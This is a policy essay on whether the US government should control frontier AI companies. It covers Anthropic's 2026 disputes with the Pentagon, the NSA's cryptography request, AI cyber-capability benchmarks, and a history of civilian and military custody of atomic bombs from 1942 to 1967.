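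The OpenAI case makes it hard to attribute the state's intervention to Anthropic's lead. Officials who fear that criminals or foreign spies will misuse a model have the same reason to restrict it whether one company has such a model or three do. Because Anthropic was first, it dealt with the government before anyone had worked out a procedure. Anthropic also received an order while OpenAI received a request, but Anthropic's bad relations with the administration could explain that difference just as well as its lead.

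### How long the lead lasted

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the Institute's simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the first result of Anthropic's Mythos Preview from the previous round of tests. By then the Institute had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete a second, harder network. Epoch AI's cyber index put GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview four or five months apart, though the margins overlap.

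By September OpenAI considered its Astra model "critical" on its own scale of cyber risk and kept the strongest of the model's cyber abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Within five months of April, then, a second company had a model that it thought too dangerous to sell without limits, though this is not a direct comparison with Mythos.

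A buyer can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without a supplier's classifier. Epoch AI mentions a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But recognising a weakness is easier than finding it in a large program, and Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in writing exploits.

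An open model with the full range of these abilities would probably take longer to arrive. Hassabis told Axios in July that open models could have then-current cyber capabilities within 18 months, so a military might wait much longer for an open model than for OpenAI.

The test results cover only models that outsiders could try. Companies test stronger models internally first, so a developer could be further ahead than its products suggest.

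### Waiting out a short lead

A short lead weakens a developer's position because the military can simply wait. Suppose that the leader in the worked example will supply its restricted model only on a three-year contract. The model is worth 80 a year to the military, and the best alternative today is worth 40. After m months a rival will offer an unrestricted model worth 95 a year at the same price. If the military signs, it gets 240 over the three years. If it waits, it gets

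(40m + 95(36 − m)) / 12

This exceeds 240 if m is below about 9.8. With a lead of four or five months, the military should refuse to sign unless the developer relaxes the restriction or lets the military leave the contract early. On a one-year contract, waiting is better only if the rival arrives within about three months. A short lead also gives the state less reason to compel the leader, because it could soon buy the same thing from another developer.

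The example assumes that every month of delay does equal harm, which was not true of Mythos. An organisation with a model like that wants to find the holes in its own systems before anyone else has an equally good model, and after a few months much of its head start is gone. This is probably why the government's cyber specialists didn't wait. For routine military work, such as summarising reports, using last year's model for a few months would do much less harm.

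If AI systems speed up AI research, a military could lose much more by waiting for a rival developer to catch up with the leader, even if rivals stayed the same number of months behind. In February the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a company with a four-month lead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its nearest rival can. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would let it handle tasks 16 times as long. The rival would still match the leader's current model in four months, but a military without that model would be much weaker in the meantime, and it could not count on its enemies being equally weak. The developer could ask for more, and the state would also gain more by compelling it.

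The lead could also grow in months if a company kept its best model for its own researchers and left its rivals with weaker ones. Mallaby's point about data centres and electricity suggests a limit, since faster research still needs chips.

### The request to pause cryptography research

At the end of 2026 the government turned to work that the companies had not released. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* summarises press reports that the NSA had asked the two companies to leave AI cryptography research to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. A new discovery about encryption prompted the request. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was valid. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough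 computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

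The NSA protects American communications and also breaks other countries' codes. A weakness is useful for the second job as long as few people know about it. The agency publicly pressed for a faster move to the new standards, so it was not simply keeping the discovery for itself. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and it was now asking for a say in which experiments AI companies run, long before there was a product for it to buy.

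If there had been only one developer, the NSA would have needed only that company's agreement, at least within the United States. In this case two companies had made the discovery independently, and VandeHei writes that Google had told the government of similar though lesser progress. If one company had paused, the others could have continued, and even a pause by all of them would not have bound researchers abroad. The joint statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. VandeHei reported the next day that it was unclear whether all the companies had done as the government asked.

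## How the US government controlled the atomic bomb, 1942 to 1967

The US government owned its atomic bomb programme from the beginning, whereas the NSA's request in late 2026 concerned research that private companies owned. The Army directed the Manhattan Project, paid for the plants and owned what they produced, while companies and universities ran the plants under contract. In 1946 Congress made that ownership law. But neither the contracts nor the law permanently settled which part of the government would keep the finished bombs, and civilian officials and the armed forces argued about it for two decades.

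### DuPont's one-dollar contract

An atomic bomb needs either a rare form of uranium or the metal plutonium, which forms inside a nuclear reactor. In the autumn of 1942 nobody had yet run a reactor. General Leslie Groves, who had just taken charge of the project, wanted a single company, the explosives and chemicals manufacturer DuPont, to design, build and operate a full-scale plutonium works. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, DuPont hesitated because reactors were far outside its experience, it was short of technical staff, and its experts thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely even on favourable assumptions. Groves told the company that no other firm could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on it.

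DuPont could have asked for a great deal in that position, but it asked mainly for protection. Smyth sets out the terms in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project. The government would pay all the costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, and DuPont would return any unspent part of its overhead allowance. The company would get no patents. In exchange, the government would protect it against losses in a field whose hazards nobody could predict.

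DuPont insisted on working without profit or patents. Critics had attacked it as one of the "merchants of death" after the First World War, and its leaders did not want to face that charge again. Its president, Walter Carpenter, also said that the company had no intention of staying in atomic weapons after the Second World War.

The patent clause suited the government too. The Manhattan District's *General Patents*, part of the Army's internal history of the project, refers to a presidential directive to control the project through patents. Officials put an assignment of patent rights into every later contract and began renegotiating the earlier ones. No contractor could then use a patent on its wartime work to block the government or set up a rival.

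The government also owned the land. In early 1943 it told about 1,500 people around Hanford, Washington, that it had acquired their property under its war powers, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. DuPont and the Army built the reactors and separation plants on the site, which covered roughly 600 square miles and included a construction camp that could hold 51,000 people.

The Army owned the site, the reactors and the plutonium, so DuPont owned nothing that it could have withheld. The plutonium went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where scientists designed and assembled the weapons. DuPont sold engineering and management, so it had no product to which it could attach a use restriction.

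DuPont controlled the engineering. It demanded full charge of design and construction, and Groves gladly agreed because this spared him from coordinating a company with a university. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago supplied the reactor physics and first chose helium to cool the reactors. DuPont initially accepted this choice, then switched to water after further study. Smyth adds that the scientists reviewed DuPont's final designs and agreed to them.

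DuPont was also free to leave. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement, and it later turned down a plea from the secretary of war, Robert Patterson, to stay. Groves called the withdrawal "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint", but the government lost only an operator and kept the plant and the plutonium. General Electric was running Hanford by 1950, when the government asked DuPont to build new reactors in South Carolina for the hydrogen bomb programme. This time DuPont wanted full responsibility for the plant and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required it. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the fee was another dollar and that the patents would again go to the government. DuPont used its bargaining power to settle how it would work and who would take public responsibility for the request, but it doesn't seem to have wanted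 any say over the weapons.

The government had a single atomic bomb project, but no company was its sole developer. The engineering firm Stone and Webster was originally responsible for all the construction, but by October 1942 the Army had decided that the parts of the project were too complicated and too far apart for one firm. Other large contractors included Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide. If one of them had tried to impose conditions, it could have withheld its labour only from the part it ran.

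### What the scientists could influence

In early May 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise on using the bomb and on postwar atomic policy, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*. Most of its members were civilians, including Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the country's wartime research, and James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state.

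Executives from DuPont and three other contractors met the committee on 1 June, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. That day the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a target of military significance. Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) notes that the project's scientists had not yet written their best-known protest.

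That protest came from Chicago, where the Metallurgical Laboratory had largely finished its part of the work. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the laboratory, told its staff about the committee's findings on 2 June. Nine days later, seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

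They argued that if other countries might agree to control atomic weapons, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any agreement needed. If no agreement was possible, there would be an arms race, and the United States should delay its start by not showing the world that the bomb worked. They thought it would take five or six years to build a really substantial stockpile. In either case, they doubted that attacking Japan with the first few bombs would do more good than harm.

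The report received a limited hearing. The Interim Committee had a Scientific Panel of four senior physicists (Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi), which Stimson's officials had created partly to calm discontent among the project's scientists, according to the Nuclear Museum. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) told the committee that their fellow scientists were divided. The panel could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The committee sided with the panel on 21 June, according to Atomic Archive.

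Army censors marked up the copies of the Franck Report in ink, and one sentence is still illegible. The report had said that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", but a censor changed the wording to refer to military tactics instead.

Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, then tried to reach the president directly. On 17 July, the day after the first test explosion, he wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) on behalf of himself and 69 colleagues. They asked for less than the report had. They conceded that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight the war, but asked Truman not to order any unless Japan had refused to surrender after seeing detailed peace terms. If Japan did refuse, they asked him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding.

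Truman never saw Szilard's petition. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols passed it to Groves. The Nuclear Museum reports that Groves kept it until August, when one of Stimson's assistants filed it as secret. Groves disliked Szilard and considered him a security problem. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* reproduces a letter Groves wrote earlier in July, asking Winston Churchill's science adviser for material to use against Szilard. Someone in the project later listed the petition's signers, marked each as "Important" or "Not Important", and noted when many of them had left their jobs. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate.

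It is tempting to blame Groves for the petition's failure, but I would not expect a faster route to have changed much.

The committee had recommended using the bomb before either protest existed, and four of the country's leading physicists had supported it afterwards. The scientists also had nothing left to withhold. On 13 July, an Army general signed a receipt for the plutonium at the test site, which the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy)'s *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes as the formal transfer of the material from the Los Alamos scientists to the Army. Szilard's petition began by saying that atomic bombs were now "in the hands of the Army" and that the decision was the president's. Compton and his three colleagues likewise wrote that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in the matter.

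### The fight over the peacetime law

The Army had run the project under wartime powers, so the government needed a permanent law. The Interim Committee (1945) was debating such a law on 19 July, more than two weeks before Hiroshima. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had drafted a bill for a commission of nine part-time members, four of them Army or Navy officers. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians on the commission. Royall replied that atomic energy was mainly a military matter and that Congress would act faster if the membership reflected this.

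Bush also thought the bill's censorship rules were too broad, and the committee generally agreed that the United States might lose its lead if it restricted publication too much. Conant wanted universities to be free to experiment with small amounts of material. Nobody at the meeting seems to have proposed leaving the field to private companies.

The Royall and Marbury draft became the May-Johnson bill, named after its two sponsors in Congress. It would have let serving military officers sit on the governing board and hold the two top executive posts. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Truman came to support a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put civilians in charge. Congress heavily amended McMahon's bill, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

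The scientists did much better here than the year before. Hiroshima had made the bomb public, so they could lobby newspapers and members of Congress without going through Groves. They also had allies with other motives. Byron Miller wrote in a 1948 article on the law, quoted by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), that some supporters feared war, some distrusted generals on principle, and many scientists were tired of arbitrary military decisions.

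The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five full-time civilian members, and gave it most of the government's powers over the atom:

- The commission owned all fissile material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the plants that could make it.
- Information about making weapons or fissile material was secret automatically, whoever produced it, until the commission released it.
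- Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. The Act cancelled existing patents of this kind, with compensation.
- A joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives supervised the commission, which had to keep it fully informed.

The armed forces got a smaller role. An officer would head the commission's division for military applications. An amendment by Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who did not want "a single closed door" between the commission and the services, created a Military Liaison Committee through which they would keep each other informed.

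During the war, the government's rights over inventions and materials had depended largely on contracts, which bound only the people who signed them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 applied to everyone, so a chemist who found a better way to make plutonium in a private laboratory could not patent the method, keep the plutonium or publish the results without permission, even if the government had not funded the work.

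Congress loosened these rules in 1954, mainly so that companies could build nuclear power stations. The new Atomic Energy Act let companies patent civilian inventions and own reactors licensed by the commission. The government remained the only legal owner of fissile material for another ten years. It kept the weapons to itself, although companies and universities still did much of the work on them under contract.

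### Truman's refusal in 1948

The commission took over the Army's bombs at the end of 1946, and the armed forces soon asked for them back. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, that the services could not be ready to use the bombs unless they had "actual custody" of them. Lilienthal answered that only the president could change the arrangement.

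In May 1948 the Military Liaison Committee defined custody as accounting for, guarding, inspecting and repairing the weapons, and making them available for training and research. Custody did not include deciding to use a bomb, which remained up to the president. But whoever had custody physically held the bombs, so while the commission had it, a general who wanted to use one without permission would first have had to get it from civilians. *Guarding the guardians*, a study of the dispute, calls this "assertive" civilian control.

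Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, defended the commission's position on technical grounds. The early bombs were complicated and needed constant inspection, and he did not think soldiers could learn to spot faults or see how to improve the design. Nichols, by then a general, argued for the services that people who would have to use a weapon in battle needed to have handled and repaired it themselves. He also wanted one chain of command from the president down to the units that would fight, because if two organizations shared responsibility for a task, confusion might leave it undone.

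Donald Carpenter, a former arms company executive who had replaced Brereton, suggested that the military take custody and give the commission access for its technical work. Lilienthal refused. When the Soviet Union then blockaded Berlin, Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany but kept the atomic bombs in the United States.

On 21 July the defence secretary, James Forrestal, formally asked Truman to transfer the stockpile, with the support of all three services and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Truman refused. In a public statement three days later he called custody "the proper function of the civil authorities". His written reply to Forrestal gave reasons including public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, and the world situation. Forrestal's office was also civilian, since the law barred recent officers from it, so both sides could claim to represent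 civilian control. According to Forrestal, Truman had hinted that he might reconsider after the November election.

### Four years of monopoly

The stockpile was very small when Truman was deciding who should keep it. When Lilienthal briefed him in April 1947, the written report left the number of bombs blank, and Lilienthal told him in person that there were about 13. None was assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them. Truman was shocked. The stockpile reached 56 by the middle of 1948 and 169 a year later.

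The American monopoly on atomic bombs affected both diplomacy and defense policy. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The plan let it keep its bombs until inspection was in place, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The secrecy rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off even Britain, whose scientists had worked on the project. The monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948, though it may have made Soviet leaders more careful about how far they took the blockade. After the crisis, Defense Secretary James Forrestal became convinced that atomic weapons were the cheapest way to provide security.

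Soviet spies had been inside the project since the war. The most important was probably Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team and passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Historians disagree about how much time the spying saved the Soviets, but a year or two is a common estimate.

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. Franck and colleagues had written in 1945 that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and eight or ten to draw level. They based this on widely known physics, the likelihood of uranium on Soviet territory and the skill of Soviet scientists, and did not mention espionage. The Central Intelligence Agency had more recent information but was less accurate. In July 1949 it still thought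 mid-1953 was the most likely date.

The Soviet test strengthened the case for a much larger arsenal, which officials had already begun to make. When Truman announced the test in September, a draft of a review he had ordered already recommended a large increase in production. Lilienthal saw no evidence for the military's figures and complained that the Defense Department was shutting his commission and the State Department out of the planning. In January 1950 Truman also ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb. By mid-1959 the United States had 12,305 nuclear weapons, so it built nearly all of its early arsenal after losing its monopoly.

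### The military takes custody

As the arsenal grew, the commission came to depend on the armed forces to maintain it. At one storage site around 1950, the commission had 11 people and the military had about 500. The soldiers were already doing the inspections and repairs that Bradbury had thought they couldn't do. This removed the commission's main practical argument for keeping custody of the weapons, which it still held by law.

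The 1946 Act let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces without a vote in Congress on each transfer. Truman first transferred only parts of bombs. The crew of an early bomb could insert its core of fissile material separately, and the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. After the Korean War broke out in June 1950, Truman let the military store bombs without their cores in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, while the commission kept the cores in the United States.

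In April 1951 Truman released some complete weapons, which went to Guam. When Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, learned that the Joint Chiefs had asked for them, he telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided. One commissioner thought the commission's custody was by then "an empty concept". But that same spring the Joint Chiefs turned down a proposal to send cores to match all the parts already overseas, calling it untimely. Two years later they wanted to send the cores, and President Eisenhower approved this for places where the United States could decide alone.

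Eisenhower made an exception for the most powerful weapons. In 1955 he ruled that the commission would keep custody of anything above 600 kilotons, about forty times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, even at military bases and on ships. The commission therefore had to post civilian custodians alongside the crews. The Pentagon objected that a civilian on a warship might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. From 1956 the commission solved this by naming the commanding officers as its custodians, so a captain answered to the commission for the largest bombs on his ship and to the Navy for everything else.

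The need for speed weakened the civilian role further. A practice alert in June 1955 had shown serious delays in handing over weapons. The next year Eisenhower approved a procedure that let certain senior commanders declare a defence emergency. The commission's remaining finished weapons would then pass to the military automatically, without a specific order from him. He also authorised in advance the use of nuclear weapons in air defence. In 1959 he gave the military custody of all the weapons already deployed with its forces, including the largest, which left it holding about 82 per cent of the stockpile.

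By then some American bombs were on the aircraft of NATO allies, and the congressional joint committee objected. Pentagon officials maintained that the United States still had custody as long as an unauthorised person would need "an act of force" to get at a weapon. Representative Chet Holifield, the committee's acting chairman, replied at a 1960 hearing that this was no longer true once the plane took off. Senator Clinton Anderson thought that loading an American bomb onto an allied plane was enough to create joint custody, and that Congress would have to change the law to allow it. In 1962 the government began fitting coded locks to weapons in Europe, so that an American guard was no longer the only barrier to using one.

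State ownership had kept companies out of these arguments but did not settle them. The president, the commission, the Pentagon and Congress were all parts of the state, and the balance of power between them shifted with each new weapon and crisis. In 1966 the commission was due to keep only about 1,800 weapons, roughly 6 per cent of the stockpile, at eight military storage sites where its staff duplicated the military's work. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing them to the military, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

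## Whether the nuclear comparison justifies state control of an AI company

The US government owned its atomic bombs from the start, so it never had to decide what to do about a private company that had built one. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks it is obvious what the government would have done. In early March 2026, days after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, Thompson applied the same reasoning to AI. Palmer Luckey and Noah Smith also took the government's side on who should have the last word, but their arguments have different premises and weaknesses.

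### Thompson's prediction

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Thompson took up a remark by Amodei, who had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson considered what would follow if that comparison were literally true. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Laws and rights hold only as long as someone with enough force upholds them.
2. Some weapons are powerful enough to limit what the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but bombing North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, is a much more complicated matter.
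3. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it.
4. AI is on course to become at least as powerful as nuclear weapons.
5. A company that builds such AI and keeps the final say over its use is creating a power that could rival the US military.
6. The company must therefore accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive.

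Thompson's conclusion depends on how powerful AI will become, since he doesn't think current models rival the military. He takes his forecast largely from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, which makes the argument awkward for the company, but the forecast could still be wrong. Someone who expects AI to level off could accept his other premises and still reject the conclusion.

In an interview with TBPN, a technology talk show, Thompson said he had not written a "normative article". When he called an independent AI company intolerable, he meant intolerable to people with power. He disliked how the dispute was going, thought the designation was probably too broad, and wanted Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance.

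Thompson was less careful in the essay. He told Anthropic to align itself with reality and said he did not want a San Francisco executive making these decisions. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objects that Thompson slips from predicting what powerful governments will do into telling people to accept it. A shopkeeper may be right that a gang will punish him for not paying protection money and still have no duty to pay.

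As a prediction, Thompson's argument only partly fits the events of 2026. Wiblin points out that a government that really saw AI companies as private nuclear powers would deal with the whole industry. It would guard the designs against Chinese spies, send Congress a bill and try to keep AI researchers on its side. In March the government was punishing one company and signing contracts with its rivals. By the summer it was restricting releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is closer to what Thompson expected. But Anthropic has neither given up its two restrictions nor gone out of business. Thompson could reply that AI isn't powerful enough yet, and he may be right, but he could keep saying so for as long as neither outcome happens.

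### Elected leaders and corporate executives

Luckey founded Anduril, which makes weapons for the US military. He argued in a post that voters can remove the people who run the military but not a company's executives. Thompson quotes and praises the post but keeps it separate from his own case. Like the Pentagon, Luckey objected to letting a supplier help interpret contract terms. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide whether that covers an aircraft carrier parked off the coast of a country that considers its presence an attack. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who wants companies to go beyond the law in choosing their customers wants a "corporatocracy".

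Luckey's argument doesn't depend on the nuclear comparison. He says that the involvement of AI changes nothing, and his reasoning would apply equally to a company that makes radios.

Wiblin replies that Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean two different things. One is that elected leaders should control the military, which hardly anyone in the dispute denies. The other is that private citizens must work on whatever those leaders want, which is more typical of China or North Korea. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* similarly argues that Americans owe their government obedience to the law, which includes freedom of contract and freedom of conscience. If Congress compelled a company to supply the military, the company would have to obey or accept the punishment for civil disobedience, but until then it has no duty to help.

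The public doesn't clearly support Luckey either. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use as said the military should use the tools however it wants. This makes it harder to call the restrictions an imposition on the people, though a poll doesn't determine who has authority over the armed forces.

Luckey's practical worry is harder to dismiss, and even the government's critics mostly accept it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he would probably have turned Anthropic down too if he had been secretary of war. He imagined Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off a Democratic administration's access to Starlink satellites if Musk judged a war unjust. No military could sensibly depend on a supplier with that power. The disagreement is over what the government may do to a supplier after turning it down.

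### The monopoly on force

Smith, an economist and blogger, starts from the idea that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force. If a private militia could defeat the army, the government could no longer make laws or protect anyone. That is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he argues that a company in sole possession of a controllable superintelligence would make its chief executive the emperor of the Earth. Several such companies would make their chief executives warlords. No state could accept either outcome, so Smith thinks that AI companies must submit to the state or try to overthrow it. (He reached this conclusion reluctantly, since he dislikes Hegseth's methods and counts Amodei as a personal friend.)

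A state monopoly on force limits who may hold and use weapons, but it doesn't require the state to own the companies that make them. Private companies build American warplanes and missiles, and DuPont ran the plant that made plutonium for the bomb. Refusing to help an army is also different from using force against it, so an engineer who won't design missiles doesn't threaten the state's monopoly. Smith's argument would justify taking a superweapon away from a company or forbidding the company to use it, but it gives much less support to making a company drop a contract term about surveillance.

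Smith could answer that AI companies, unlike missile makers, keep the weights and can run the model at any time. That would be a serious problem if the model could defeat an army. Even then, the state might deal with it by controlling who can run the model and inspecting how they use it, without taking over the company's research or civilian business. Smith's later complaint that the public can use AI agents without licences or monitoring is also about regulation.

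### Private property and arbitrary power

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that defence contracts routinely let companies limit how the military uses technology, though he agrees that this sounds wrong. A telecommunications company may rule out certain countries, and an aircraft maker may certify a jet only for certain conditions. Anthropic's term on autonomous weapons was partly like the jet's certification, because it also rested on doubts about reliability. Ball still thinks Anthropic was using a contract to make policy, which companies should probably not try and militaries should probably not accept.

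Ball objects to how the government responded. The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract, advised its contractors not to accept such terms from their own suppliers, and written a purchasing rule for AI in classified work. Instead it threatened Anthropic's whole business. Ball imagines the military demanding Google's search data on individuals around the world and threatening Google with the same designation if it refused. Even if the government paid for the data, Google would have lost most of the control that ownership normally gives, because it could neither set terms nor refuse the deal. Ball expects investors to charge more for lending to AI companies that face this risk, and foreign governments to put more effort into building their own models.

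Ball also warns readers not to equate "democratic" control with government control. An official who threatens a company on his own initiative is part of an elected government, but no voter or legislator has approved the threat. Someone who shares Ball's concern could still accept strict state control under a law that Congress had debated and courts could review.

The nuclear precedent supports Ball on this point, because the government's permanent powers over atomic energy came from a statute that Congress had debated. Ball doubts that Congress can still legislate this way. He says that people who want results no longer seriously plan on passing a law.

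Wiblin had called for more government oversight of AI for years, and critics accused people like him of hypocrisy for defending Anthropic. He answers that someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to reopen them. Likewise, a person can want the government to test every frontier model for safety and still object when it punishes one company over a contract. Wiblin's examples don't settle how much control is right, but they show that supporting regulation doesn't mean supporting a takeover.

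### Patel's case for many developers

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), Patel agrees with Thompson that it is crazy to entrust such an important technology to private companies. But he thinks giving it to the government would be no better, because nobody is qualified to look after superintelligence.

Patel compares AI to industrialisation rather than to a bomb. Factories made chemical weapons and bombing raids possible, yet free countries banned or regulated particular weapons instead of giving the state a right to take any factory it wanted. He would treat AI the same way, with laws against destructive uses such as cyberattacks and laws limiting the government's own use of AI. The United States did seize many factories during the Second World War, but it gave them back afterwards.

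His other reply to Thompson is that Anthropic has about half a dozen competitors. If a government can buy a comparable model elsewhere, it has a very weak case for overriding the property rights of a company that won't sell. Competition also makes any one company unlikely to become the rival power Thompson describes.

Patel is much less confident that competition protects people from the government. He estimates that using AI to watch all of America's roughly 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. This assumes that a model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (the small units in which models process data) per frame and ten cents per million tokens. He expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, so two years later the same surveillance would cost $300 million a year. Even if the three leading companies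 all refused to help, the government could wait about a year and use an open-weight model. He therefore admires Anthropic's refusal mainly for the norm it sets, and thinks that only laws can prevent mass surveillance.

Patel is also wary of the regulation that many AI safety advocates want, because officials could describe a model that won't assist with surveillance as a threat to national security, or a model that criticises the president's tariffs as manipulative. He admits he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a future government could not abuse in this way.

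### Command, control and the Manhattan Project label

Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear weapons policy, wrote in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that the comparison is useful as a warning about leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree.

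Gibbons thinks the comparison fails because the president and AI executives face different restraints. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the cabinet can invoke the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful order to launch, whereas AI executives answer to investors. The restraints on the president might work better for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a launch takes minutes and a decision to train or release a model usually takes months. But Gibbons wants oversight and rules that apply to every developer, and does not conclude that the president should take over the companies.

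Gibbons also criticizes the use of "Manhattan Project" as a label for AI development. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, for example, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons recalls that Albert Einstein signed a letter in 1939 warning President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany might be building atomic bombs, and later called signing it his biggest regret. Germany never came close to a bomb, and the American project continued after Germany surrendered. A government that thinks of AI as a second Manhattan Project may feel the same wartime urgency, but Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers.

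### Money and customers

Mint's opinion column *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the development of the atomic bomb and of AI polar opposites, because the government began and oversaw the bomb project, while private companies began and paid for AI. To control an AI company today, Congress would therefore have to take a working business from its shareholders, whereas in 1946 it only had to keep what the government already owned.

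Thompson explained to TBPN why AI started in private hands by comparing it with the early chip industry. Intel co-founder Robert Noyce would sell chips to the government but would not design them for it, because the costs came up front and only a mass market could repay them. AI is a far more expensive version of the same business. Thompson estimated that the industry invests close to $1 trillion a year, roughly the size of the US defence budget, while government AI contracts are worth single-digit billions.

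A single project would not have to duplicate all that spending, but it would still need either civilian customers or a very large subsidy. Unlike the wartime bomb programme, an AI company has customers to lose. If the state took it over and foreign businesses left because they no longer trusted it, the military would have a developer with less revenue. But civilian uses do not refute Thompson, because a technology that runs much of the economy and also wins wars would give its owner more power than a bomb does, and the state would care more about who owned it.

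### Copies and new versions

The government could control nuclear weapons largely by controlling uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to track. Minval Politika's Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay notes that nuclear material is much easier to account for than the components of AI. Thompson also accepts this difference. Model weights are files, and a thief could copy them without removing the originals.

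AI models are easy to copy, which makes it easier for the state to obtain one but harder to be the only holder. If the military only wants to use the current model, it needs a copy and enough computers, and the company can continue as before. If the state wants to prevent anyone else from having such models, owning one company won't achieve much unless it also guards the weights and restricts rival developers. Chips and data centres are AI's closest equivalent to uranium because they are expensive, physical and fairly easy to find.

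Bombs also stay useful for much longer than AI models. The government could replace DuPont and keep making plutonium, but it would struggle to replace the researchers who build each new model, for the reasons jhallard gave. State ownership would therefore secure much less of what the military needs from AI than it did with the bomb.

### Secrecy and safe custody

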